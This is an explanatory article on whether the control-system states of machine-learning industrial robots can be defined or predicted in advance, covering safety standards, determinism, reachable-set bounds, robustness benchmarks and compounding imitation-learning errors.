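# Predictability of control-system states in machine-learning robots, and whether they can be defined in advance

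## What a robot's control system is and what its states are

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools in a factory under automatic control. Its control system, or controller, is the hardware and software that reads the sensors, computes the next movement and drives the motors. In most factories, a programmer has written out what the controller does, position by position. Safety engineers have relied on this program to list the conditions the machine might be in and check them before anyone stood next to it. In a machine-learning robot, a computer produces part of the controller by fitting it to recorded examples or through trial and error. An engineer who opens the file for that part finds only numbers, not instructions that someone wrote. Whether anyone can still define the states of such a controller in advance depends a good deal on what "state" means,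 and engineers use the word for at least four things.

### The robot cell and its control loop

The safety standard for robot installations from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines a robot as the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. A robot system is the robot plus a gripper or other tool, with its sensors. A robot application also includes the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. People on the factory floor usually call the whole installation, including its safeguards, a cell.

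The classic arm has six rotating joints, or axes. In DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers, the first three are the main axes, which carry the hand through space, and the last three are wrist axes, which turn it. Sensors inside the arm measure the angle and speed of each joint, while cameras, force sensors and laser scanners measure its surroundings. A programmer uses a hand-held unit called a teach pendant to move the arm and record positions.

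For example, a six-axis arm at a bench might pick mixed metal parts out of a bin, one at a time, and set each in its proper tray. A camera hangs over the bin. A worker at the same bench, within the arm's reach and with no fence between them, tips in new parts and takes full trays away. A laser scanner measures how close the worker is, and a learned policy (the function that turns camera images and other observations into robot actions) produces the picking motions.

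The scanner and the emergency-stop buttons are part of the cell's safety circuit, which can slow or halt the arm whatever motion the rest of the controller has commanded. For example, the circuit can trigger a protective stop. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a draft vocabulary for the field, defines this as an interruption that halts motion for safeguarding but keeps the program logic so that work can restart easily. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace-safety inspectors, describes stricter design and testing requirements for the safety-related parts of a control system than for the rest.

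The controller moves the arm by repeatedly correcting its position and speed. The textbook chapter *Linear control of manipulators* describes how the controller compares each joint's measured position and speed with the desired values, then uses the errors to compute how much torque each motor should apply. A simple version multiplies each error by a constant and adds the results. According to Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide*, this loop runs 500 times a second on the company's current arms, so a hand moving at one metre per second travels two millimetres between corrections.

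This fast motor loop needs a higher level of the control system to supply the desired positions. A stored program does this in a conventional cell. The learned policy replaces that program in the bin-picking cell, without requiring any change to the motor loop.

### Four things called "state"

In the least detailed sense, a control system's state is its operating mode: automatic, manual or stopped. ISO's drafters describe the mode as the robot's "control state", which can be confusing because a controller's state includes much more than its mode.

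"State" can also mean the physical state, which is the joint positions and speeds together with the surroundings, including where the parts lie in the bin and where the worker's hand is. *Real-time Services*, a data packet specification from the Korean robot maker Doosan Robotics, includes both kinds of state. One field holds the mode and has three possible values. Another, named "robot state", has eleven, among them standby, moving, teaching and emergency stop. A further field holds goal positions for six joints, each a 64-bit number, and the specification does not list their possible values. Even rounded to whole degrees, six joints with one full turn each allow about 2.2 quadrillion arrangements, not counting differences in speeds, parts and people. An arm that tried a new arrangement in every cycle of a 500 Hz loop would need about 138,000 years to get through them all.

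The controller also has a memory, which holds information from earlier moments, such as the current line of the program, a count of parts picked, or the last few camera images. Memory can be easy to overlook. On Universal Robots' controllers, for instance, an input variable keeps the last value it received, so an old command can still be in effect after the device that sent it has stopped transmitting.

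One accident that OSHA recounts shows why a robot's physical state is a poor guide to its other states. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then signaled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. The waiting robot would have looked stopped to a bystander, but its controller was still in automatic mode and its program needed only one signal to resume motion.

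The last sense of "state", the learned parameters, exists only in machine-learning robots. These parameters are the numbers that training has adjusted. A small network has thousands of them, and the largest have billions. Two robot arms can have the same mode, the same memory and the same view of the same bin, and still reach for different parts because their parameters differ.

Three of these belong to the controller, and together they make up what will be called the control-system state: everything that, with the next inputs, fixes what the controller does next. Write *q* for the operating mode, *m* for the memory, *θ* for the learned parameters and *o* for the latest observations. At each step a learned controller computes an action

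*a* = π(*o*, *q*, *m*; *θ*)

and updates its memory, where π is the policy. (A policy that also draws random numbers complicates this, which is a question of determinism.) The control-system state is the triple (*q*, *m*, *θ*). The physical state is not in it. It reaches the controller only through *o*, and only as well as the sensors measure it: a part hidden under another part in the bin is in the physical state and may be missing from the observations altogether.

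### A conventional cell as a table

The upper layers of a conventional robot's control-system state have few enough values to list in full. OPC Foundation's *7.10 OperationStateMachineType Definition*, from an industry body that publishes common data formats for factory equipment, defines only three states for a robot's program: Idle when it cannot start, Ready when it can, and Executing when it is running. Universal Robots' *Operational Mode* gives the rules for changing mode on a real arm. Several of these rules involve an enabling device, a switch that the operator must hold in its middle position for the arm to move in manual mode. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm. The table combines the two layers.

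| Layer | From | To | Condition or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Manual | Automatic | Operator first restores any suspended safeguards |
| Mode | Automatic | Manual | Arm can move only after the operator releases the enabling device and presses it again |
| Mode | Either | Recovery | Arm breaks a safety limit and stops; it may then move back under a fixed restriction |
| Program | Idle | Idle | Robot remains unable to start |
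| Program | Idle | Ready | Robot becomes able to start |
| Program | Ready | Idle | Robot ceases to be able to start |
| Program | Ready | Executing | Start command |
| Program | Executing | Ready | Stop command |
| Program | Executing | Idle | Execution ends and the robot cannot restart at once, for instance after an error |

A safety engineer can check this table line by line. For each row, the engineer puts the robot in the "from" condition, applies the cause, and confirms that it arrives in the "to" condition. The engineer then checks the pairs that are missing from the table. Three program conditions give nine ordered pairs, of which the table permits six, and the missing pair that matters is Idle to Executing. If the engineer can make a robot that is not ready begin to move, the controller has a fault, and somebody can find the faulty line.

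The hardware helps enforce the defined modes. ANSI, the American standards body, explains that under the current robot standard, the mode selector should lock in each position, and each position should allow exactly one mode. OPC Foundation's *10.4 OperationalModeEnumeration* also includes a value called "Other" for times when no valid mode exists, such as during start-up, when the robot is not calibrated, or when the safety system itself has failed. The specifications also list five ways to stop, from a controlled halt along the programmed path to a "QuickStop", which brakes as fast as the motors allow and may take the arm off that path.

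Conventional robots can still surprise people. OSHA calls their movement predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, but notes that some movements in a complex program happen so rarely that workers do not expect them. One program may also call another that runs at a different speed. DGUV listed "unforeseeable changes of position and speed" among the hazards of robots in 2015, well before learned policies reached factories. The difference from learned policies is that these movements usually surprised someone standing in the cell, while someone with the program could have looked them up.

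The table also leaves out the physical state. Engineers have limited that state with mechanical stops, boundaries in space and speed caps, such as the 250 millimetres per second that applies when a person programs the arm from close by. They have never listed 2.2 quadrillion arm positions for any robot.

### The vocabulary of machine safety

How strict those limits must be depends on risk. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical report on safety functions that use AI, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In a risk assessment, assessors go through the tasks people do around a machine, find the hazards in each and judge the risks. In the bin-picking cell, one hazard is that the gripper crushes the worker's fingers against the rim of the bin. ISO says in the introduction to its standard that robot applications vary too much for anyone to list all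 their significant hazards, which is why each application needs its own assessment. OSHA asks for separate assessments even for identical robots in one plant, since one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard through the robot's design, for instance by using a lighter arm. They then add guards and protective devices, and finally warnings and instructions.

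A safety function is a machine function that reduces a particular risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The protective stop that the scanner triggers is an example. Its purpose is to reach or hold a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is under control. Standstill is often a safe state, but an arm that stops with a hand pinned beneath it is still hurting someone.

Standards grade how reliably each safety function must work. Machine builders use two scales, performance levels (PL), which run from a to e, and safety integrity levels (SIL), which run from 1 to 3 in machinery. Neither scale covers how well the robot does its task, such as picking parts. At PL d, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour of operation is between one in ten million and one in a million. Both scales also set requirements for how engineers develop the design and the software, because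 some failures are systematic rather than the result of worn parts. A systematic failure comes from a design mistake or another fixed cause, recurs whenever that cause is present, and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the procedures or whatever else produced it.

Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, while validation shows that the system and its specification suit the real use. Suppose the specification for the bin-picking cell requires the arm to stop within half a second of the scanner's signal. Engineers verify the system by timing the stop, and validate it by finding out whether half a second is soon enough, given how fast real workers reach into the bin.

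The first of these is especially hard to apply to learned functions. ISO/IEC observe that developers of such functions work less from a specification and more from data. For example, no document states how the policy should grasp a bent bracket lying under two bolts. There are only recorded grasps, so a verifier has little specification to compare the policy with.

### Where learning enters, and whether it stops

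Machine learning can be used for a small or large share of a controller's functions. At the low end, it is used only for perception. A neural network locates a workpiece in the camera image, and an ordinary program uses that position to plan the arm's motion. The network may get the position wrong, but the arm still moves only in ways the program allows.

A developer can also hand over a single skill to a learned module. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, on an electric-motor production line where two six-axis arms worked beside people without a fence. They kept a conventional scheduler with explicit states and transitions like those in the table, and they kept motions taught in advance for the regular parts of the job. Learned modules handled the steps where parts vary: grasping the motor, threading soft cables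 into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres to spare, and soldering. Each module had defined inputs and outputs and signalled success to the scheduler when it finished.

In a run of 5 hours and 10 minutes, the cell produced 108 motors, and 322 of 324 cable operations succeeded. In the two failures, the learned success check signaled success before the cable was fully seated, and the cable came loose during later handling. The scheduler followed its transition table correctly, but the signal it acted on was false, so an engineer checking the table line by line would not have found the fault.

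Kim and colleagues also use a neural network for safety monitoring. It detects obstacles from laser measurements and makes the arm slow down or stop. Using a learned component is riskier here than for a soldering skill, because a person's protection depends on the network's output.

At the far end, one policy produces the whole behaviour. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the brackets in the left tray", and outputs robot motions. The robot can keep the same table of modes, selector and Start command, but "Executing" now means that the policy is choosing the motion, where before it meant that the robot was running a program somebody could read. Kim and colleagues decided against using a single policy because they wanted to keep the predictability and precision of conventional control wherever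 the work was regular.

Whether training ever ends also matters. In a frozen controller, *θ* stays constant once the robot is in service, so the controller that engineers tested is the one that runs, and only its mode and memory change. A controller that goes on learning alters *θ* as it works. ISO/IEC warn that this undermines earlier verification and validation, because the behaviour "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" original. Many real systems fall in between, with parameters that stay fixed for months until the maker sends an update. EU law has its own disputed term, "self-evolving behaviour", for machines that develop through learning. Retraining can change a controller with very little data. Kim and colleagues improved their first cable and soldering policies with 19 extra demonstrations, which totalled less than a minute of data, most of it for soldering.

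In the bin-picking cell, the learned policy controls the whole picking motion, from the camera image to the arm's next position. The mode selector, the scanner and the protective stop are conventional. The policy keeps a few recent images in memory, and its parameters change only when someone installs a new version.

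## Deterministic, predictable and definable in advance

"Non-deterministic", "unpredictable" and "undefined" describe different properties, and a robot can have any one of them without the others. The policy in the bin-picking cell, for example, computes the same function between software updates, but the worker at the bench cannot predict which bracket the arm will reach for. People often use all three words interchangeably for such a robot.

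Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated knowing a machine's internal state and predicting its behaviour as separate matters. He proposed teaching a machine roughly as one teaches a child. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

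### Five properties

A controller is **deterministic** if its current state and next input determine both what it does and what state it enters next. *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* (Lee, 2016) defines determinism the same way for models in general, as the initial state and the inputs allowing exactly one behaviour. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it. A table of six entries, one for each combination of the three positions and two lever settings, gives the wheel's next position.

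Lee's later article *Determinism* adds that determinism is a property of models, not of physical objects, because it depends on what the modeller counts as an input. If an engineer's model of the cell leaves out the lamp over the bin, two runs that look identical in the model can end differently. Including the lamp's brightness as an input explains the difference.

A system is **predictable** when a particular person or tool, with particular information, can work out beforehand what it will do, to a stated accuracy and over a stated horizon. The claim that a robot is predictable can be checked only if it includes such details, as in "The hand will stay within two millimetres of its programmed path for the next ten seconds." *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* illustrates the difference between predictability and determinism with a clock in a locked drawer. The clock runs regularly, but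 people outside the drawer don't know its state and so can't say where its hands are. Even philosophers of science have confused the two. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) points to Karl Popper, who defined scientific determinism as the doctrine that the future state of any closed system can be predicted.

A set of states is **definable in advance** if someone can write a description, before the robot is used, that determines whether any given state belongs to the set. The description can be a list or a rule, such as "Joint 1 stays between −170 and 170 degrees", which covers infinitely many angles. The set may contain all the states the robot can reach, or only those it is permitted to be in. Engineers can define the permitted states without knowing anything about the policy, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay in them. Someone has to prove that it will or build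 something that enforces it.

**Reproducible** means that a repeated run gives the same result. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework for robots built around a version of this property. Under fixed timing rules, the same recorded inputs produce the same outputs, whatever order the computer runs its tasks in. Engineers can then replay a run if they have logged the inputs, the timing and any random outputs. With such a log, even a policy that acts at random is reproducible, while a deterministic controller may not be if nobody recorded one of its inputs. Replay can help someone investigate an accident afterwards, but a worker standing in front of the arm cannot use it.

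An action is **explainable** if someone can give reasons for it that another person can check. The explanation often comes after the action. In the accident that OSHA recounts, the robot restarted when a worker cleaned a sensor's reflector, which is easy to explain, but the worker did not expect it. Conversely, an operator who has watched a policy take the topmost bracket thousands of times can predict the next pick fairly well without knowing why the network selects it.

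### Hard cases

| System | Deterministic? | Can anyone predict a single run? | Can anyone bound it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen neural network | Yes, if the order of arithmetic is fixed | One step ahead, by running a copy on the same image | Yes, though tight bounds take heavy computation |
| Very large conventional program | Usually, but task timing can spoil it | Often, with the code and the inputs | Often, by analysing the code |
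| Policy that samples its actions, with a hard speed limit | Only if the random numbers count as state or input | Not without the random numbers | Yes, from the speed limit |
| Controller that is still learning | Only if all its future training data count as input | Poorly, beyond the next update | Yes, with bounds that hold for any parameters |
| Double pendulum | Yes | For a short time | Yes, from its energy |

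A frozen network performs a long series of arithmetic operations, so in principle it gives one output for each input. An engineer with a copy of the network and the current camera image can predict the robot's next action by running the copy on that image. The engineer can't predict the action a minute ahead this way, because the image at that point will depend on how the brackets settle after each pick.

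Real processors complicate this a little because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) is 1. As *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains, a processor that adds numbers in parallel can therefore return different totals depending on how it combines the partial sums. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that Nvidia does not guarantee bit-identical results across processor designs for any routine in cuDNN, its neural-network library. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that even with random sampling switched off, language models' outputs changed with the number of requests processed together and the number of processors sharing the work. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed most of the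 problem. So when an engineer tests a policy on a workstation and installs it on a different processor, the installed function is very nearly the one tested. Whether the difference matters depends on how sharply the policy reacts to small changes.

Conventional programs can be just as hard to predict from their inputs and outputs alone. Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester computer of 1950 at about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰. He had also written a small program for it that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Anyone who had the program could have worked it out. Similarly, a very large conventional controller has far too many states to list, but an engineer can read its code and sometimes prove a fact about a whole class of states at once.

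A conventional controller may not be deterministic in practice. Zhao and colleagues describe how robot software built on ROS, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, often behaves differently depending on the order in which tasks run. The behavior of a robot with no learned parts can therefore be harder to reproduce than that of a frozen network on fixed hardware.

Many learned policies, however, use random numbers on purpose. A diffusion or flow-matching policy starts from a list of random numbers, called noise, and refines it step by step into a short sequence of motions. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows that when a vision-language-action model attempted the same task in the same scene with different noise, some runs succeeded and others failed. Slight early differences in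 the motion changed the next observation, which changed the next motion, and the runs diverged.

Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, removed this randomness by giving frozen policies the same noise at every step. Well-chosen noise improved the policies' performance on 46 of 51 benchmark tasks. But similar choices of noise could lead to substantially different actions, so a policy with fixed noise may still be hard to predict even though it is deterministic.

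Whether a sampling policy counts as deterministic is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this out for language-model agents, and their argument carries over to robots. As long as the random-number generator is left out of the description, the action is a draw from a probability distribution:

*a* ~ π(· | *o*, *q*, *m*; *θ*)

Once the generator's state *r* is included, and the arithmetic is fixed, the same step is an ordinary function:

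*a* = π(*o*, *q*, *m*, *r*; *θ*)

A software generator keeps *r* inside the controller, so *r* is part of the memory *m*, and the control-system state still determines the action. If the random numbers come from a physical noise source, they are an input. An observer usually cannot tell which source a robot uses. Turing remarked that a machine whose choices follow the digits of π can look just like one that chooses at random.

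A controller that goes on learning can still have fixed rules. Turing resolved this apparent paradox by distinguishing the lesser rules that learning changes from the rules for changing them, which stay the same. In a learned controller, the training algorithm is fixed and changes *θ*. The whole system can be deterministic if every future training example and any random numbers count as inputs. But this is little help in predicting what the arm will do next month, because next month's *θ* depends on next month's brackets. Training can also be extremely sensitive to small changes. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial parameters led to a vastly different final model.

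Developers often keep a learning controller random so that it tries new actions. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluates a vision-language-action model only with noise added at each refinement step. A deterministic version was available, but the policy is meant to keep learning in use and would never run without noise. Turing also thought it "probably wise" to give a learning machine a random element, because learning is a search and random search often works well.

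### One trajectory or all of them

A double pendulum is two rods hinged end to end and left to swing. It has no learned parts and no randomness, and its equations of motion fit on a few lines. At intermediate energies its motion is typically chaotic, which means that a small error δ₀ in the measured starting position grows roughly exponentially, as δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. A forecast that must be accurate to within ε therefore lasts only about

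*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(ε/δ₀).

If errors grow tenfold every second, someone who measures the starting state to within a thousandth of a degree can forecast to within one degree for three seconds. A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast to six seconds.

Other behaviour of the same pendulum can be predicted much better. *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum* (Haham and Kol, 2026) calculates the average rate of seemingly random flips, in which one of the arms passes over the top, to within 1% of the rate in simulations. For some pendulums, flips can be ruled out without solving the equations of motion. With equal arms of length *L* and equal masses *m* at their ends, it takes an energy of 2*mgL* to stand the second arm upright while the first hangs down, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Standing the first arm upright takes at least twice that. If the pendulum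 has less energy than 2*mgL*, neither arm can flip, from any starting position, however long the pendulum swings. For one-kilogram masses and half-metre arms, the threshold is about 9.8 joules.

The energy argument works because it covers every trajectory at once. The set of all states that a system can get to, from given starting states and under given inputs and disturbances, is its reachable set. Write *R*(*t*) for the states reachable at time *t*. To predict a trajectory, someone has to name the one state in *R*(*t*) that will actually occur. To predict a set, it is enough to find some *S*(*t*) for which

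*R*(*t*) ⊆ *S*(*t*).

Such an *S*(*t*) is called an over-approximation because it contains every reachable state and may also contain some that the system never reaches. If none of the states in *S*(*t*) is dangerous, the robot is safe at time *t* whichever trajectory it takes.

Suppose the bin-picking policy samples its actions, and a limiter outside the policy keeps every point on the arm and gripper at or below 250 millimetres per second. Whatever actions the policy samples, the gripper is within 250*t* millimetres of its starting point after *t* seconds, so it cannot touch a resting hand 300 millimetres away for at least 1.2 seconds. If the hand is moving towards the gripper at one metre per second, that minimum falls to 0.24 seconds. The calculation does not depend on the policy's parameters *θ*, so these bounds still hold after retraining and during continual learning. They no longer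 hold if the limiter fails or a worker reaches faster than the engineer assumed.

Such a crude bound reduces production. After 1.2 seconds the set touches the resting hand, even if the policy has never moved the arm in that direction, so the cell may have to slow the arm because of a motion that was not going to happen. Engineers can get tighter sets by taking the policy's computation into account, but this is much harder.

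Other guarantees allow a small probability of leaving the set. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, contrasts a limit on the probability of collision with a deterministic bound. It found that when researchers describe uncertainty only with fixed bounds, readers often cannot tell how likely those bounds are to hold. "The camera is accurate to five millimetres" might mean always or 99 times in 100. Small probabilities also add up. At 720 picks an hour, a one-in-a-million chance of collision per pick means one expected collision in about 58 days of continuous running.

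### Deterministic at core, or stochastic?

Safety specialists disagree about whether AI in machines is deterministic, predictable or definable in advance. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the German accident insurers' magazine, calls AI systems deterministic at their core. Beckers says people often perceive them as non-deterministic because tiny changes in the conditions can have a large effect on a decision. For example, a slight flicker of a lamp might send a robot's gripper to a different bracket, which would look random to a worker.

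*Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* (Plassa and Oshiro, 2023), a white paper for the Japanese automation company Omron, classes AI as stochastic. It starts from a common way of detecting faults, which is to run two identical channels on the same input and compare their outputs. A disagreement shows that one channel has failed only if the channels are deterministic, because two healthy stochastic channels may also disagree. Plassa and Oshiro conclude that "stochastic decisions are made when AI systems fail", and that such systems therefore cannot be part of a robot's safety-related controls.

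Beckers's description fits a frozen network that draws no random numbers. Comparing the outputs of two channels that run such a network works if the comparison allows a small tolerance for rounding and the policy does not magnify rounding differences into different actions. Omron's description fits a policy that draws fresh noise in each channel, although an engineer could make the comparison useful again by feeding both channels the same noise.

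Much of the white paper's case does not depend on randomness. One of its examples is a fault in a neural network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, where engineers have trouble finding it. Diagnosing the fault would be hard even if the network were perfectly deterministic. Omron's best argument may be that a learned system's error rate shifts as its inputs drift away from the training data, whereas the usual reliability calculations assume a constant failure rate. That shift would also occur in a deterministic system.

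Beckers insists on a deterministic core but also thinks that classical methods cannot give a rigorous safety proof for AI systems, citing the systems' sensitivity, their opacity and the impossibility of testing every scenario. Determinism guarantees less here than either description might suggest. If two identical channels both misclassify a worker's glove as a bracket, their outputs will always agree, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

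## How a learned controller reaches states nobody anticipated

When a policy mistakes a worker's glove for a bracket, its learned parameters have produced that output for that image, without any component failure or programming error. Such situations can arise from the bin-picking arm's training data, its own motion, a newly worded order or the worker at the bench. A remedy for one of these causes often does nothing for the others.

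### Situations missing from the training data

Suppose developers trained the picking policy on 400 recorded picks of dry steel brackets under the factory's ceiling lights. Then the factory changes supplier, and the new brackets arrive coated in oil, which creates a bright reflection along the edge where the gripper should close. The policy still produces a motion, because a network returns numbers for any image of the right size. But training fitted the parameters only to the recorded images, so nobody knows whether the motion for an oily bracket is good.

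Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those a robot meets in use. *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, 2021), an article from two German workplace-safety bodies, points out that training data are only a subset of all possible inputs. A manufacturer therefore cannot reliably rule out that some input will lead to a wrong decision during the machine's life.

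Robot data are also scarce compared with the text and pictures that other AI systems learn from. In *Which AI for robotics?*, Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider close interaction with people possibly the hardest case, because people vary a great deal, experiments near them need extra safeguards, and ethical rules limit what researchers may record. The data are therefore scarcest where a wrong motion could hurt someone. Simulation can fill some of the gaps, but Billard and colleagues note that simulators can be inaccurate about contact forces and soft surfaces, both of which matter when a gripper closes on a glove.

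### Moving the camera, the lights and the parts

Researchers measure the effect of such shifts by changing one thing at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten released policies that did well on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. It varied the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the object layout, the image noise or the wording of the instruction. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) ran the same tests on newer policies. The table gives success rates in percent.

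| Policy | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (Fei and colleagues) | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 26.8 |
| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| Policy tested in *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 83.9 |
| Policy introduced in *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 91.2 |

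Policies have improved a lot in a year, but they still fail on some altered tasks. The one in *E0.5* (2026) succeeded on 88.8% of all 10,030 altered tasks, and on 84.4% of those with a moved camera. The changes that cause the most trouble also differ from policy to policy. The *ΔWAM* policy performs almost as well when the arm starts in a different position, but its success rate drops to 58.4% when the objects are rearranged. An engineer who knows which changes make one policy fail therefore can't assume that the same ones will affect its replacement.

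Developers can remove a particular weakness once they know about it. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions lowered the success rate of π0.5, the successor of π0, by 16 percentage points, but lowered that of a policy designed for configurable cameras by only 0.8. The effect of a camera change also depends on its timing. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), one policy's success rate was 11 points higher when the camera moved in the middle of a task than when it moved before the start, apparently because progress made before the change helped the arm find the object.

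Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, made similar changes on a real arm that costs about $200 and works inside a lit box. They trained the policies on 500 demonstrations and ran each task 15 times under each condition. When they moved the wrist camera two centimetres to the left, π0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 40% at folding a towel and from 47% to zero at putting blocks in a box. With only the room lights on, its success rates were 73% and 13%. ACT, an older and simpler policy, fell from 60% to 7% on the towel.

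The lighting result looks worse than those from some simulations. *RoboLab* (2026) reports 90 to 100% success in simulation across shadows, colour changes and a 500-fold range of light intensity. Camera noise may explain the gap, since a real camera's picture gets noisy in dim light and a simulated camera may not reproduce this. The two studies agree about the wrist camera, which was mostly close to its normal position in *RoboLab*'s successful runs. Knocking the camera bracket could therefore change the arm's behaviour more than switching off half the lamps.

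All these figures measure task completion. An arm that stops short of the bracket and an arm that swings across to the worker's side of the bench both count as failures, so a success rate is a poor measure of how dangerous the failures are.

### Small changes that tip the output

A two-centimetre shift changes every pixel in the image. Much smaller changes can matter when the policy is close to a switch between two actions. Engineers describe this sensitivity with a constant *L*, the smallest number for which

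‖π(*o*) − π(*o*′)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*o* − *o*′‖

for any two observations *o* and *o*′, with the rest of the control-system state unchanged. If *L* is small, similar images always lead to similar motions. If it is large, they may not.

A flickering lamp can change which of two brackets the gripper reaches for. If the policy's internal scores for the brackets are 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order. Some switching of this kind is unavoidable, since even an ideal policy must choose one bracket, and a compromise would put the gripper down in the empty space between them. In a conventional program, the engineer can find the line of code that makes the choice. In a network, the choice depends on a boundary between "left bracket" and "right bracket" in the space of all possible images, which no engineer specified.

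*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) shows that even minor changes in a simulator's images can affect a learned controller's performance. In its tests, OpenVLA ran with identical parameters in two versions of the same simulator, which draw some surface textures slightly differently from the same files. OpenVLA succeeded in 78% of runs with one version and 88% with the other.

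Settings outside the network can have a similar effect. Many policies output a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy processes a new image. π0.5 completed 391 of 400 simulated tasks with the documented settings, but only 365 with the 50-step chunks specified in its own configuration file. An installer might change this setting without thinking of it as a change to the controller.

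### Errors that build on each other

The arm's own errors can also take it outside the training data, even when the brackets, lights and camera stay the same. In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert, such as a person guiding the arm. A skilled person rarely lets the gripper drift, so the recordings contain few images of a gripper in the wrong place. If the policy puts the gripper three millimetres too far left, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, so the next action is slightly worse. A second later the gripper could push the bracket under its neighbour, and the camera would then show a scene that is in none of the recordings.

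Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage this can do. Suppose a pick takes *T* steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 0 means nothing is wrong. Let ε_*t* be the probability that the policy's action at step *t* differs from the expert's in the situations the expert encounters, and let ε be the average of ε_*t* over the *T* steps. A developer can estimate ε by comparing the policy's actions with the expert's in recordings that the policy was not trained on.

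Now imagine two copies of the cell that start with identical bins. The expert drives one arm and the policy drives the other. The two cells stay identical until the policy first takes a different action, and the chance that this happens at step *t* is at most ε_*t*. After that the policy may be in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case it does as badly as possible on all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding up the possibilities gives

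extra cost ≤ Σ ε_*t* (*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* Σ ε_*t* = ε*T*².

The last step holds because the ε_*t* add up to ε*T*. If the policy issues 100 actions a second and a pick takes five seconds, then *T* = 500. With an error rate of ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.001 × 500² = 250, which is half the maximum cost of a pick. If each mistake added cost only at the step where it happened, the expected cost would be ε*T* = 0.5.

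Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach the quadratic limit. For example, a policy could get the first step of a 500-step pick wrong half the time and make no other mistakes in familiar situations. Its average error rate is 0.5/500 = 0.001, but if the arm never recovers, half of all picks go wrong from start to finish, for an average of 250 wrong steps per pick. If the same errors are spread evenly over the pick and the arm never recovers, the average is about 107. If the arm recovers at once, it is 0.5. So a developer can't predict much about the arm's behavior from 99.9% agreement with the expert alone.

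### Letting the policy make its mistakes in training

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Developers first train a policy on the expert's recordings and let it drive the arm. The expert then marks the right action for every situation the arm got into. The developers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. After some rounds, the data include examples of how to recover when the gripper is three millimetres off or the bracket is stuck under its neighbour.

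After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

extra cost ≤ *uT*ε_*N* + a constant,

where ε_*N* is the average error, over the situations collected in *N* rounds, of the single policy that fits them best. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For *u* = 1 and ε_*N* = 0.001, the part that grows with *T* is back to 0.5.

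The bound is better than quadratic only when *u* is small. An expert can correct a nudged bracket in a few steps, so *u* is small in that case. But if the gripper knocks the bracket behind the bench, even an expert can't save the rest of the pick, so *u* is about as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

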